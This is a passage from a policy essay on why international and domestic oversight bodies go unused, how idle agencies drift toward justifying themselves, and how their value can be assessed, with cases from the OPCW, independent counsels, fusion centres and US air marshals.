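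An easy first case would help make challenge inspections look normal, but the Chemical Weapons Convention makes one difficult to arrange. States must refrain from unfounded requests, so two friendly governments can't request inspections of each other just to set a precedent. The OPCW has run many mock inspections, but these don't make any government readier to request a real one.

Some members of the Chemical Weapons Convention have not prepared for a real challenge inspection. The convention obliges them to tell the OPCW where inspectors can enter the country and which radio frequencies they can use. By the end of May 2025, 51 members had named no point of entry and 107 had provided no records on frequencies. Trapp describes similar neglect in the convention's first years, so decades of disuse may not be the cause.

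### A commission that needs consent

The International Humanitarian Fact-Finding Commission, established under Article 90 of the first Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions (1977), is even harder to activate. It can open an inquiry only if a state requests one and the accused state consents. The accused state can agree to an inquiry into a particular case, or it can consent in advance through a general declaration, which applies only between states that have both made one.

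In October 2015 an American aircraft attacked a hospital run by the charity Médecins Sans Frontières in Kunduz, Afghanistan, and killed 42 people. Within days, the charity called for an inquiry by the International Humanitarian Fact-Finding Commission. Neither the United States nor Afghanistan had made the declaration accepting the commission's authority to investigate, so the commission could only offer them its services, and neither government accepted.

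The commission's first case, in 2017, came from the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe (OSCE) rather than from a state. The OSCE was monitoring the conflict in eastern Ukraine when, on 23 April, an explosion hit one of its vehicles in separatist-controlled territory. It killed an American paramedic, Joseph Stone, and injured two other people. The OSCE asked the commission to lead a forensic investigation, and the two organisations signed an agreement on how to do it.

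The investigators concluded that the vehicle had most likely driven over an anti-tank mine, and that whoever laid it had not been targeting the OSCE. They also found that laying such a mine on a road civilians used violated the laws of war. They didn't say who had laid it, because their task was to establish what had happened, not who was to blame. The investigation was useful, but it is little evidence of whether Article 90 works, because no state had accused another.

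In November 2019 Russia withdrew the declaration that the Soviet Union had made thirty years earlier. President Putin had told parliament that the commission had in effect failed to perform its functions since 1991, and that there was a growing risk of states abusing its powers for political ends. These two complaints are hard to reconcile, but the commission's long disuse gave Russia a convenient reason to leave.

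But consent can't fully explain that disuse. Ukraine had made the same declaration as Russia, so for more than five years after Russia seized Crimea in 2014, either country could have requested an inquiry into the other without new consent, but neither did. Since Russia withdrew its declaration, an inquiry into Russia's conduct would need Moscow's agreement. The UN commission of inquiry on Ukraine doesn't need that agreement, so Ukraine and its allies have little reason to try the older body.

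### Inspectors who can start by themselves

The OPCW's staff and the Fact-Finding Commission cannot act until somebody asks them to. An obvious remedy is to let inspectors open cases themselves. The IAEA formally has this power, since it can seek a "special inspection" if it judges that a state's information about its nuclear activities is inadequate.

The International Atomic Energy Agency has seldom used its power to demand special inspections. In 1993 it demanded one in North Korea, which refused and announced that it would leave the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. In 2007 Israel bombed a building in the Syrian desert that the United States later identified as a nearly finished reactor. Heinonen (2010), who had recently stepped down as head of the agency's inspection department, argued in *The Case for an Immediate IAEA Special Inspection in Syria* that the circumstances strongly warranted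 such an inspection and that the agency's reluctance put its authority and credibility in question. The agency never carried one out there, although in 2011 it concluded from other evidence that the building was very likely a reactor.

Giving inspectors the initiative shifts the burden of making an accusation from a government to an international official. That official needs member states' cooperation for everyday work and answers to a board of 35 governments. A refusal would also show how little the agency can do by itself. The agency may therefore prefer to keep negotiating, much as governments did over Syria.

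### Which triggers are likely to go unused?

| Procedure | Who can start it | Must the accused state agree? | Record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Challenge inspection | Any member state | No | No requests by July 2025 |
| Inspection of further Syrian sites | Any OPCW member | No | No requests, as Trapp reported in 2019 |
| OPCW Fact-Finding Mission | The Director-General | Yes | Repeated investigations in Syria since 2014 |
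| OPCW technical assistance visit | A state that wants help on its own territory | No | Three visits to Ukraine by October 2025 |
| Fact-Finding Commission inquiry | A state | Yes, in advance or for the case | Two activations of the commission since 1991, the first by the OSCE |
| IAEA special inspection | The agency | No, but it can refuse in practice | Very rare |

The need for consent only partly explains why oversight powers go unused. It does keep the Fact-Finding Commission away from states like the United States, but the OPCW's Fact-Finding Mission also needed Syria's consent, and it investigated for years. Nobody has used the two procedures at the top of the table, even though they don't require consent.

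A better predictor is whether somebody has to make a public accusation and bear the consequences alone. Suppose exposing a violation would be worth 2 to each of 50 governments, but the government that made the accusation would lose 10 through retaliation, reduced trade and exposed sources. Exposure is worth 100 in total, but a government that acts alone has a net loss of 8, so each waits for another to act. At least six would have to split the loss equally for each of them to gain. This is why Greengarden's proposal for a joint request makes sense, even if it wouldn't prevent retaliation. The convention allows any member to request an inspection because a violation harms them all, but this also means no particular member has to act.

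A strong oversight power is even more likely to go unused when a milder alternative exists. A government under pressure to respond to a chemical attack can call for a fact-finding mission and truthfully say that it has acted. The strongest of many options may therefore stay unused even when violations are common. The milder procedure isn't necessarily a mistake, since without it there might have been no investigation at all.

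Disuse can then reinforce itself. If a body receives fifty requests a year, one more is routine, and an inspection that finds nothing is soon forgotten. But a government that makes the first request in thirty years has to explain why this case is worse than all the cases other governments let pass.

These conclusions rest on half a dozen international procedures, several of which are well known because they are hardly ever used. But they fit the one comparison of two triggers for inspection at the same site, Barzah. Nobody ever requested a challenge inspection there, but inspectors went in repeatedly once the Council had ordered two visits a year, because no government had to make a new accusation each time.

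## How do idle bodies drift toward justifying themselves?

A body that nobody calls on still has to request a budget every year, and it is hard to make a strong case after a year in which nothing happened. Self-justification drift occurs when a body gradually chooses tasks, measures and warnings that defend its existence rather than serve its mandate. This can happen without dishonesty, since most staff believe in their work and each step can look reasonable to them.

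A new task isn't proof of drift, because the staff may not have chosen it. Troy, Whitman and Wiser (2025), in *Federal Agencies and the Future of Presidential Power*, point out that political change tends to transform both the subject and the scope of US agencies' missions.

### How the drift happens

The economist William Niskanen gave the best-known account of budget-seeking in his 1971 book *Bureaucracy and Representative Government*. A larger budget brings officials more staff, prestige and often pay, and they know much better than legislators what their work costs. Suppose an inspectorate's first training exercise of the year is worth 9 to the public, the next 8, and so on down, while each costs 5. The public does best with four exercises, which are worth 30 and cost 20. But if the inspectorate can make parliament a take-it-or-leave-it offer, it can ask for nine, which are worth 45 and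 cost 45, leaving the public no better off than with none.

Outsiders can hardly judge how much readiness is enough, so an idle body has the private knowledge that Niskanen had in mind. But it seldom has the bargaining power, because it is usually small and has few grateful clients. The political scientist Patrick Dunleavy argued in 1991 that senior officials often prefer interesting work in a small, prestigious office to running a big one. In an idle inspectorate, that preference might lead to too much research and too few dull drills.

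The sociologist Robert Merton argued in 1940 that following rules can also become an end in itself. An organisation trains its staff to follow rules that serve some purpose, and rewards them for it, until they follow the rules even when doing so defeats the purpose. Idle inspectorates are especially prone to this because they have no real inspections to expose useless rules. A team could spend years perfecting the forms for sealing samples without checking whether it can get the samples to a laboratory before they decay.

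Some organisations lose their purpose by succeeding. President Franklin Roosevelt founded the National Foundation for Infantile Paralysis in 1938 to fight polio, and its March of Dimes campaigns helped to pay for Jonas Salk's vaccine. When researchers announced in April 1955 that the vaccine worked, the foundation had about 3,000 local chapters, and the disease they were fighting was disappearing. In *The Volunteers* (1957), the sociologist David Sills thought the foundation was well placed to find another goal because many of its volunteers already saw it as more than a polio charity. It turned to birth defects in 1958 and still works on the health of mothers and babies.

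This is the standard example of an organisation outliving its goal, but it's a poor example of the harm that can result. The foundation relied on donations, so anyone who disliked the new cause could stop giving, whereas taxpayers can't choose to stop funding an inspectorate.

Exaggerated threats are harder to detect. An idle body is often the main source of information about the danger it guards against, which gives it a reason to exaggerate that danger. Herley's argument about unfalsifiable safeguards implies that a warning without a date can never be proved wrong. But a reason to exaggerate isn't evidence that the body is doing so. Its warnings may be right, since the people paid to watch for a rare danger are often the ones who know most about it.

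A body with no results to show can still count its meetings, reports and training days. These counts may be accurate, but they do harm when staff start choosing work to raise the total, because ten easy reports raise it more than one difficult one.

When a case finally arrives, investigators are under pressure to produce a finding, because closing it quickly without one could waste their only chance in ten years to show what they can do.

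An idle body can also fail in the opposite way, by no longer looking for reasons to exist and only keeping up its formalities. The UN Trusteeship Council supervised territories on their way to self-government. The last of them, Palau, became independent in 1994, and the Council suspended its work that November. It still exists because abolishing it would mean amending the UN Charter, and its members meet occasionally to elect officers. This does little harm, since people know the Council has no territories left to supervise. A safety inspectorate that only kept up its formalities would do much more harm, because the public would think it was still checking for hazards.

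| Pattern | Who gains | What an observer would see |
|---|---|---|
| Budget-seeking | Managers | Requests grow while the mandate and the danger stay the same |
| Means become ends | Staff, who are safe if they follow the rules | Perfect paperwork that nobody has tested |
| A new goal | Staff and loyal supporters | The new goal appears just as the old one is met |
| Exaggerated threats | The body, and firms that sell protection | Undated warnings, especially at budget time |
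| Activity counts | Managers who need figures | Totals of reports or visits, with nothing about their effects |
| Making the most of one case | The investigators | The scope widens as the first suspicion weakens |
| Ceremony | Governments that want to appear well supervised | Meetings happen on schedule and decide nothing |

### Fire departments that seldom fight fires

Fire departments, though not oversight bodies, offer good data on what happens when people held ready for one kind of emergency take on other work. US departments answered 10.8 million calls in 1980 and 37.3 million in 2019, according to NFPA Journal's *Fire Loss 2019* (2020). Medical and rescue calls rose from 5.0 million to 24.5 million, accounting for nearly three-quarters of the increase. Fires fell from about 3 million to 1.3 million, or 3% of all calls. Medical calls already made up almost half of the total in 1980,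 so the change had begun much earlier.

The fall in fires has since stopped. The U.S. Fire Administration's *Statistics* page shows about 1.35 million fires in 2015 and slightly more in 2024, when they made up 3.7% of responses.

In California, panels of citizens called civil grand juries examine local government. The Santa Clara County Civil Grand Jury's *Fighting Fire or Fighting Change?* (2011) describes fire departments' move into other emergencies as a way to save jobs and keep stations open as "business" declined. In that county, 4% of calls were for fires and 70% were medical. Yet departments typically sent a fire engine and three firefighters to every emergency, and usually only one of the three was a paramedic. An engine cost about $500,000, compared with about $100,000 for an ambulance.

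The grand jury asked fire chiefs why crews took their engines to medical calls. Some said that the trips kept the equipment working and exercised the crew. Another answer was that they got some productivity out of people who would otherwise be standing by, which comes close to admitting the charge. A better reason was that a crew with its engine can go straight from a medical call to a fire. The grand jury thought this was seldom necessary and cited one interviewee's estimate that over 75% of calls were single events. But by that estimate, up to a quarter of calls were not single events, so the need may not be so rare.

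Dennis Compton, a former fire chief, replied in Firehouse's *Can Civil Grand Juries Double as Political Tools* that the grand jury worked in secret and that politics could easily influence the process. He also noted that some findings nearly matched the positions of private ambulance companies. The warning is fair, because those companies would gain from the grand jury's advice. But Compton didn't dispute the call figures or explain why so many medical calls need a fire engine.

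Using fire crews to answer medical calls seems sensible, because a city that spreads them around to reach fires within minutes has also put them close to most heart attacks. The way departments answer the calls is harder to defend. A 2003 study by Sunnyvale's public safety department found that lighter vehicles arrived sooner, particularly if they were already roaming the city, but the department couldn't win enough support to change. By the grand jury's account, the firefighters' union also defeated an attempt to bring ambulance crews into the city's fire stations. Resisting a cheaper way to do the medical work looks much more like self-justification than doing the work does.

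Medical calls also use up some of the capacity held for fires. A crew that answers eight calls a day, at 45 minutes each, is away for six hours, so there is a one in four chance that it is busy when a fire starts at a random moment. That capacity still matters because fires have become rarer but not milder. The National Safety Council's *Fire-related Fatalities and Injuries* gives 8.9 deaths per 1,000 reported home fires in 2024, compared with 7.1 in 1980. Medical calls keep the engine running but give the crew no practice at putting out fires.

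### Investigators with only one case

An independent counsel was a US prosecutor whom a panel of judges appointed to investigate a particular senior official. The office was ad hoc, but it shows what can happen to investigators who have one case and no other work.

The independent counsel law grew out of the Watergate scandal. In October 1973 President Nixon had the special prosecutor who was investigating him dismissed, in what became known as the Saturday Night Massacre. *Learning the Right Lesson from Watergate* (2013) recounts that Congress eventually responded by passing the law in 1978. The Attorney General had 90 days to look into an allegation, without subpoenas or a grand jury, and then had to request an independent counsel unless there were no reasonable grounds for further investigation. An Attorney General therefore found it hard to avoid requesting one, unlike governments, which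 have found the drawbacks of requesting a challenge inspection too great.

The Supreme Court upheld the independent counsel law in *Morrison v. Olson* in 1988 by seven votes to one. Most of Justice Antonin Scalia's dissent concerns the constitutional powers of the president, but the last part is about incentives. Scalia observed that ordinary prosecutors have more cases than they can pursue. They will usually drop a lead with a 5% chance of a conviction if another case offers 50%. An independent counsel has no other case, so even the 5% lead is worth following. Scalia imagined how frightening it must be to face a prosecutor and staff "with nothing else to do but to investigate you".

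He added that such a counsel has no basis for comparison, so a technical violation can look like a crime worth charging. The staff also select themselves, since they are lawyers willing to interrupt their careers to pursue one particular person. If the investigation goes beyond its original scope, the counsel can ask the judges to extend that scope.

Some later investigations fit this description well. Lawrence Walsh spent nearly seven years and about $47 million on the Iran-Contra affair, in which officials secretly sold arms to Iran and diverted some of the money to rebels in Nicaragua. Kenneth Starr began with an Arkansas land deal and ended up investigating President Clinton's affair with an intern. David Barrett was appointed in 1995 to investigate whether Henry Cisneros, the housing secretary, had lied to the FBI about payments to a former mistress. Cisneros pleaded guilty to a misdemeanour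 in 1999 and was fined $10,000. Barrett then investigated whether officials had obstructed his work, and didn't publish his final report until 2006. His investigation cost more than $20 million in total.

These cases are notorious, but others went quite differently. The first prosecutor under the law took about six months to clear President Carter's chief of staff of a drug allegation. Alexia Morrison, the counsel in Scalia's own example, investigated the former Justice Department official Theodore Olson for about two years and decided not to charge him. A long investigation isn't always the investigator's fault either. Walsh's team took several years to find important notes that officials had not handed over.

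The main defence of the institution is that the usual alternative has a worse conflict of interest. A Justice Department brief opposing the law fairly described its rationale, which is that personal or political loyalties may prevent, or appear to prevent, a president's subordinates from investigating his colleagues properly. Scalia trusted voters to punish a president whose prosecutors behaved unfairly. Point of Order's *A Government of Men* (2025) objects that Scalia gave no good reason to expect presidents to restrain abusive prosecutions rather than encourage them. Voters are an even weaker safeguard when a president protects a friend, because they may never learn what the case file contained.

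Both sides have a point. Ordinary prosecutors may drop a case too early when the suspect is powerful, and a counsel with only one case may pursue it for too long. Giving the counsel several unrelated cases would reduce that second risk without restoring the president's control.

Scalia feared that the Court had "permanently encumbered the Republic" with the institution, because no politician would dare vote to repeal a law called the Ethics in Government Act. No repeal was needed, because the law had an expiry date and Congress let it lapse in 1999. Starr himself had advised the Senate not to renew it. Lawfare's *Morrison v. Olson Is Bad Law* describes the decision to let it lapse as bipartisan, with Democrats who had once praised the 1988 ruling now passing around Scalia's dissent. The Justice Department now appoints special counsels under its own regulations to investigate high officials.

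### Fusion centres and the number of reports

After the attacks of September 2001, US states and cities set up fusion centres, partly funded by federal grants, where police and other agencies pool information about possible terrorism. Terrorist plots are rare. If there were seven a year nationwide, each of 70 centres would encounter one every ten years on average, and its staff would have to find other work in between.

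In October 2012 a Senate subcommittee published the results of a two-year investigation. Its staff examined 13 months of intelligence reports that Department of Homeland Security officials had drafted at the centres. Of 610 drafts, the department's reviewers cancelled 188, often because they contained nothing useful or might have violated people's rights. One cancelled draft described a motorcycle club's leaflet telling members to be courteous to the police and choose a designated driver if they had been drinking.

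Only 94 of the 386 unclassified reports the department published had any connection to terrorism. The subcommittee found none that had uncovered a terrorist threat or helped to disrupt an active plot. It also found that the department didn't evaluate these officials on the quality of their reports, and that the department's estimates of federal spending on the centres ranged from $289 million to $1.4 billion.

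The Department of Homeland Security called the investigation out of date and misleading. According to Dansky (2012) of the American Civil Liberties Union, the subcommittee's own parent committee issued a statement denouncing the investigation and crediting the centres with a "significant role in many recent terrorism cases". The Los Angeles Times' *Anti-terror data centers criticized* (2012) reports that officials had cited a 2009 plot to bomb the New York subway as a success. The subcommittee had examined several such success stories but couldn't confirm that the centres had contributed as much as the department claimed, or that nobody else would have done the same work.

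The subcommittee's evidence is strong on the quality of the reports but weaker on whether the centres were useless, because police officers there could also pass tips straight to the FBI, and those tips wouldn't appear among the 610 drafts. A federal official paying for counter-terrorism may see a report on drug smuggling as drift, but the state government that runs the centre may want such reports.

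Some of the trouble may have begun with how officials promoted the fusion centres. emptywheel's *The Senate Report on Fusion Center Fails to Ask or Answer* (2012) quotes an official named Riegle, who told investigators that access to local information was "a selling point to the Feds", not really a principal reason for federal support. If a body's founders oversell it, its staff have to appear to keep the founders' promises.

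### Do agencies live for ever?

If self-justification always worked, governments would rarely close an agency. Kaufman (1976), in *Are Government Organizations Immortal?*, found some evidence that they rarely do. By Lewis's (2002) count in *The Politics of Agency Termination*, only 27 of the 421 US agencies Kaufman covered had ended. But Lewis points out that Kaufman compared the agencies that existed in 1923 with those that existed in 1973, so he missed the short-lived agencies that were created and abolished between those years.

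Lewis instead followed 426 US agencies created between 1946 and 1997, and found that 251 had ended by 1997. *Bureaucratic Deaths*, in The Wilson Quarterly, reports this as 59%, while Lewis's article gives 62%.

But he defines an ending fairly broadly, to include an agency that changes its name, location and function, even if most of the staff carry on elsewhere. When Congress abolished the Interstate Commerce Commission in 1995, it gave the remaining work to a new Surface Transportation Board. Organisations seem to end quite often but their functions much less often, so ending an unnecessary kind of oversight is harder than the 59% suggests.

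The closures also don't show that governments identify useless agencies and close them. In Lewis's analysis, an agency's risk of ending rises by about two-thirds when the president is from a different party than the one in office when the agency began. Agencies created by statute face about half the risk of those created by executive action. Lewis didn't measure how well agencies did their jobs. He also left out advisory commissions and multilateral agencies, so his figures are weak evidence about bodies like the CTBTO.

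Carpenter and Lewis, in *Political Learning from Rare Events*, argue that politicians end agencies only after learning about them, so the risk of closure doesn't simply fall as an agency gets older. They also expect fewer closures when money is tight, if closing an agency is itself costly. An idle body gives politicians little to learn from, so it may survive longer than a busy agency of the same quality. But it may have nothing to show a hostile government.

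### Telling adaptation from self-justification

One test is to ask whether a government would give the task to this body today if nobody were doing it yet. The CTBTO easily passes for sharing tsunami warning data, because its sensors already record the waves. Fire crews pass for responding to heart attacks in many towns, though they might not need to bring a fire engine. The test would also have been useful each year in the Cisneros investigation. After the guilty plea in 1999, the question would have been whether anyone would appoint a new independent counsel just to pursue what was left. The body shouldn't be the only one to answer, so a government could also ask a rival agency or the finance ministry.

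*Does the task use up the capacity held for emergencies?* An easy test is to pick a day at random, tell the staff to drop their routine work, and time how long they take to be ready. Staff can spend all year on a task and still pass, provided they can leave it at once. But even a task that takes few hours, such as giving lectures abroad, can fail if it takes away the only two people who can interpret a faint radiation reading. Some tasks, like a rostered seismologist's day job, add to readiness.

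*Who chose the measure of success?* A body that picks its measure after seeing the year's results will naturally pick a flattering one. Someone who loses nothing if the body looks bad should choose the measure in advance and say what result would count as failure. Even then, the measure can be poor. In Santa Clara County, the ambulance authority, not the fire departments, set the standard for medical calls, which was on-time arrival in 90% of cases. Every department scored 95% or more. But any vehicle that arrived on time counted as a full success, and a better standard would also have taken into account whether it was the vehicle the patient needed.

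## How can the cost be justified when nothing happens?

A record of years without violations is weak evidence that an inspectorate works, though it is the obvious evidence to offer a finance ministry. Suppose an official thinks there is a 50% chance that an inspectorate works, and that the chance of a violation in any year is 2% if it does and 10% if it doesn't. The chance of five years in a row without a violation is then 90% if the inspectorate works and 59% if it doesn't. After five such years, the official should be about 60% confident that it works, up from 50%.

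If violations are rarer, a quiet record is even weaker evidence. With yearly chances of 0.2% and 1%, five quiet years raise the official's confidence only to 51%. Reaching 90% would take about 273 quiet years at these rates, compared with 26 in the first case.

These figures assume that somebody notices every violation. If outsiders notice only half of them, five quiet years in the first case raise confidence to 55% instead of 60%. If only the inspectorate is looking for violations, quiet years can even lower confidence in it. Suppose a good inspectorate notices every violation and a bad one only a tenth. The good one will then report a violation in 2% of years and the bad one in about 1%, so five quiet years lower the official's confidence slightly, to 49%.

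A violation is much stronger evidence. If one occurs after the five quiet years in the first case, confidence falls from 60% to 23%. An official who became more confident in the inspectorate over the quiet years should therefore lower that confidence by much more than it rose after a single year with a violation. For a better answer, evaluators need evidence other than violation counts.

### Counting the plans that people dropped

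One possibility is to ask people what they decided not to do. Competition authorities, which can block mergers and punish cartels, have tried this more than most oversight bodies. They have a strong motive, because successful deterrence leaves them with fewer cases to show. The Centre for Competition Policy (2017), a British research centre, points out that a perfect regime would deter every cartel, so the direct benefit of breaking up cartels would be zero.

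In 2007 the accountancy firm Deloitte surveyed lawyers on behalf of the UK's Office of Fair Trading, then one of the country's competition authorities. According to an article on the economics site VoxEU, the survey found that companies abandoned or altered about five mergers for each one that the authorities blocked or modified. The article calls this a lower bound because the survey covered only plans that companies dropped or changed after taking outside legal advice, and companies often decide without it.

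Five might also be too high. Lawyers may overestimate the influence of their own advice. A company that has run out of money for a merger may prefer to blame the regulator. And some of the abandoned mergers might have been harmless, in which case the survey counts a harm done by oversight as a benefit.

The article goes further and concludes that every enforcement action affects five potential mergers. That doesn't follow from the survey, because five to one is an average. Blocking one more merger might deter ten others or none.

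An idle body can't use the ratio, because multiplying zero cases by five gives zero. If companies became so cautious that the authority had nothing left to block, this calculation would suggest that there was no deterrence, even though deterrence was complete. The number of dropped plans is much more useful here than the ratio.

Other surveys have produced very different results. The Centre for Competition Policy cites estimates that the OFT deterred between 5 and 28 cartels for each one it uncovered. It also cites estimates that companies abandon 4–18% of planned mergers because they expect the authorities to object, and modify a further 2–15%. Together, these ranges imply that oversight changes 6–33% of planned mergers. The figure of 28 cartels matches the one in London Economics' *The impact of competition interventions on compliance and deterrence* (2011), which surveyed more than 800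 companies and a small number of legal advisers. That report also estimated that 12 infringements were deterred for each case about abuse of a dominant position and 40 for each case about commercial agreements.

The Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), which replaced the OFT, found good evidence of a substantial deterrent effect in its literature review *Deterrent effect of competition authorities' work*, but little that helps to work out how much any particular action deters. *Wider benefits of competition policy and enforcement*, a later CMA review of 17 papers, again concluded that deterrence is worth a multiple of the direct benefits and is hard to estimate precisely. This evidence supports having a competition authority but doesn't show how large its budget should be.

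A survey for an idle body could be more careful than these. It could ask company lawyers to describe one plan that changed in the past two years, who raised the objection and what the company would have done otherwise, instead of asking for a total. It could also include a made-up commission in the list of bodies. If 10% of respondents say they changed a plan for fear of a commission that doesn't exist, the researchers know roughly how much of the real body's score comes from respondents being polite.

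### Tests that don't wait for a violation

Evaluators can also break the rule themselves, under controlled conditions, and see whether anyone catches them. The US Transportation Security Administration (TSA), which screens airline passengers, regularly sends testers through checkpoints with forbidden items. *Aviation Security* (2017), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the federal government for Congress, shows how much the results depend on who runs the tests.

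Nearly 95% of airport screeners passed every part of their 2015 annual proficiency reviews at the first attempt. But covert tests by the TSA's own inspectors in the same period found vulnerabilities, the details of which are secret. TSA staff at local airports also ran covert tests. Screeners did worse when a contractor hired by the agency repeated these tests at 40 airports, so the local results had probably overstated how well screeners performed.

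A staged violation mainly tests detection, but researchers at a centre funded by the Department of Homeland Security told GAO that it could also provide information about deterrence if covert testers chose their own method of attack. The defences that testers go out of their way to avoid are probably the ones that would deter a well-informed attacker. The idea is good, but testers don't face prison or death, so their choices show what they expect to work, not what a real attacker would fear.

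If an oversight body acts only on complaints, a staged violation should test the potential complainants as well as the body. A company could let evaluators plant evidence of a skipped safety check without telling its staff. The evaluators would then count how many people report it and to whom, which would help estimate r, the chance that somebody invokes the body.

Response times are easier to measure, with unannounced calls like the one suggested for the CTBTO's roster. But a faster response is valuable only if delay does harm. If the evidence will last for years and nobody is in danger, a commission that assembles in three days does little more good than one that takes thirty.

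The most direct way to measure deterrence is to stagger coverage. A new inspectorate rarely has enough staff to cover a whole industry at once, so the government can draw lots to decide which sites it covers first. The audit experiment in Java used much the same logic. Suppose the inspectorate covers 50 factories for two years while 50 others wait, and the yearly chance of a violation is 2% at a covered site and 10% at an uncovered one. Evaluators can expect 2 violations in the first group and 10 in the second, a noticeable difference. If the chances are instead 0.2% and 1%, they can expect 0.2 and 1, so they would learn almost nothing.

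When violations are rare, evaluators do better to count something more common that leads to them, such as missing safety checks. They should also watch for violators who move to sites still waiting for inspection. That would widen the gap between inspected and waiting sites even if the total number of violations stayed the same, making the inspectorate look more effective than it is.

### The break-even rule

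None of these measures puts a monetary value on a body. Break-even analysis avoids some of the difficulty by asking how much harm the body would have to prevent to cover its cost. A government should keep the body if

yearly cost < (fall in the yearly probability of a violation × harm from a violation) + (yearly probability of an emergency × harm saved by a faster response).

Suppose the body costs £20 million a year and guards against a violation that would do £5 billion of harm. If deterrence is its only benefit, it must lower the yearly probability of a violation by 0.4 percentage points to justify its cost, or prevent one violation every 250 years on average. Suppose there is also a 2% chance each year of an emergency in which the body's faster response would save £300 million. That is worth £6 million a year, so deterrence has to cover only the remaining £14 million, and the required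 reduction is 0.28 points.

How hard it is to achieve a fall of 0.28 percentage points depends on how likely a violation would be without the body. At 5% a year, the body has to prevent only about one violation in 18. At 1%, it has to prevent more than a quarter of them. At 0.2%, even perfect deterrence is worth only £10 million a year, which is less than the body costs. Anyone who uses the rule should therefore state the starting probability as well as the fall.

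The cost should also include what the body makes others spend, such as the time companies lose to inspections and false alarms. If the emergencies are themselves violations, the rule should use their probability with the body in place. Otherwise it counts the harm from some violations twice, once for preventing them and once for responding to them.

The US Department of Homeland Security uses a version of this break-even analysis. *The Benefit-Cost Analysis of Security Focused Regulations* (Farrow and Shapiro, 2009) reports that security rules have largely not been subject to the full cost-benefit analysis that is routine for transport, environmental and safety rules, partly because the probabilities and consequences involved are so poorly understood. The break-even rule leaves the probability unknown, but it narrows the question from whether the body is worth its cost to whether a particular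 fall in the probability is believable, which people can at least debate.

### Armed officers on a few flights

US air marshals are armed officers who travel on some passenger flights to stop hijackings. Like an idle oversight body, they spend most of their time waiting for something that doesn't happen, and their managers defend them largely as a deterrent. They are one of the few idle forces with a published, detailed break-even analysis.

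There were 33 air marshals before the attacks of September 2001 and between 2,500 and 4,000 about a decade later. *Terrorism Risks and Cost-Benefit Analysis of Aviation Security* (Stewart and Mueller, 2013) puts their cost at $1.2 billion a year, including a $950 million budget and about $250 million for the seats that airlines had to give them. The marshals had made several dozen arrests since 2001, none related to terrorism.

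Stewart and Mueller consider only a repeat of the 2001 attacks, in which hijackers seize an airliner and crash it into a building. They assume a loss of $50 billion, which falls between about $10 billion for an attack like the one on the Pentagon and $100 billion for one like those on the World Trade Center. They then estimate how much the marshals add to everything else that could stop the hijackers.

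1. Eleven kinds of security before boarding, from intelligence work to checkpoints, each have a 10% chance of stopping a hijacker. Together they stop 69%.
2. On board, passengers have a 5% chance, the crew 10%, any other law enforcement officers 1% and the hardened cockpit door 75%. With these, the total rises to 93%.
3. Marshals would almost certainly stop a hijacking if they were there. Outside estimates put them on less than 5% of flights, but Stewart and Mueller assume a 10% chance, because marshals favour flights that seem risky.
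4. The marshals therefore stop about a tenth of the 7% that gets past everyone else. This is about 0.6 percentage points, which Stewart and Mueller round up to 1.

Marshals who cost $1.2 billion a year and stop 1% of attempts pay for themselves only if there are at least 2.4 attempts a year. Stewart and Mueller call these "otherwise successful" attacks, meaning attempts that would succeed if there were no security at all. The other layers of security would stop most of them. For attacks that would get past all the other layers, the break-even rate is about one every four years.

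Under the rule above, the same figures mean that the marshals must lower the yearly probability of a successful attack by 2.4 percentage points, or prevent one every 42 years, to justify spending $1.2 billion a year against a $50 billion harm. That target doesn't sound absurd. The programme looks so poor mainly because the model assumes that marshals are missing from nine out of ten hijacked flights, so the dispute is about how much they achieve.

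Stewart and Mueller say that attacks are nowhere near frequent enough to justify the cost. But the observed frequency is the frequency with marshals flying, and the break-even rule depends on the frequency without them. This part of the critics' case therefore relies on the absence of attacks, just as the officials' case does. Stewart and Mueller also test the assumption that marshals stop 25% of the attempts that get past other security measures, partly to allow for more deterrence. The marshals then reduce successful attempts by 1.7 percentage points, and there would still have to be about 1.4 attempts a year for them to break even.

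Stewart and Mueller acknowledge that most of their inputs are judgements. The layers of security also may not work independently. For example, passengers might hesitate to tackle a hijacker because they assume that a marshal will. Marshals, unlike cockpit doors, can switch to different flights at short notice if a new threat appears. The analysis is persuasive about the scenario it covers, but it doesn't settle what marshals are worth against other threats.

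Counting arrests is a cruder test, and supporters of air marshals fairly object to it because a marshal who deters a hijacking arrests nobody. Police Magazine's *Fly the Deadly Skies* (2015) attacked a congressman for calling the marshals useless because they made so few arrests. But supporters who reject this test need to suggest other evidence that could count against the marshals.

### What the auditors found, and what followed

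The US Transportation Security Administration spent $800.6 million on federal air marshals in the 2015 financial year, about a sixth of its spending on the six security measures that the Government Accountability Office (GAO) examined in a 2017 report. Officials said that deterring attacks was one of the marshals' main contributions, but GAO found that they had no data on whether the marshals did so, because deterrence is hard to model and measure.

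The officials' evidence was that nobody had hijacked a US airliner since 2002. The arithmetic at the start of this section suggests that this record can raise confidence in the marshals only a little. It also coincides with hardened cockpit doors and with passengers who now know what a hijacking may mean, so the marshals can't take all the credit. Other TSA officials had more specific evidence for a different measure. In 2014 an online al-Qaeda magazine advised attackers to avoid airports that used it. One article is limited evidence, but it comes from the people the agency wants to deter.

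GAO thought deterrence could be assessed, and suggested simulations in which testers play would-be attackers. It also cited White House guidance that recommends proxies, which are easier to measure and closely tied to the intended result. A senior TSA official agreed that a method was feasible, and said it might show the point at which extra marshals add little. TSA's risk office had asked for money to study deterrence, but the request was on hold because funds were short, which seems odd given that the agency was spending $800 million a year on marshals.

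The Department of Homeland Security, to which the TSA belongs, accepted GAO's recommendation to look for ways of assessing deterrence. It noted that this might require proxies and assumptions about what attackers would choose to do. Six weeks after GAO's report, the department's inspector general published a summary with the verdict in its title, *FAMS' Contribution to Aviation Transportation Security is Questionable* (2017). (FAMS is the Federal Air Marshal Service.)

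GAO later reported that, from 2018 to 2021, TSA analysts studied how attackers change their plans when they see a defence. The studies covered marshals, checkpoints and baggage checks. The analysts examined how the agency could push attackers towards less dangerous choices by making a defence more visible, more frequent, more credible, harder to avoid or less predictable. Officials used the results when they considered a screening requirement for aviation workers, and GAO closed the recommendation as implemented.

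That was progress, but GAO's account includes no estimate of how many attacks the marshals deter and no mention of a change in the number of marshals. GAO had asked the agency to pursue methods, so the agency could comply without finding out whether the marshals were worth their cost.

The agency made less progress in deciding where to send the marshals. GAO (2016) had recommended changes to how the service assigns marshals to flights. The service carried out a risk assessment for domestic flights, but in November 2020 it was still reviewing its overall approach, and GAO closed another of the recommendations as not implemented. GAO reports that Congress gave the marshals $735 million for the 2023 financial year and that the service requested $843 million for 2025.

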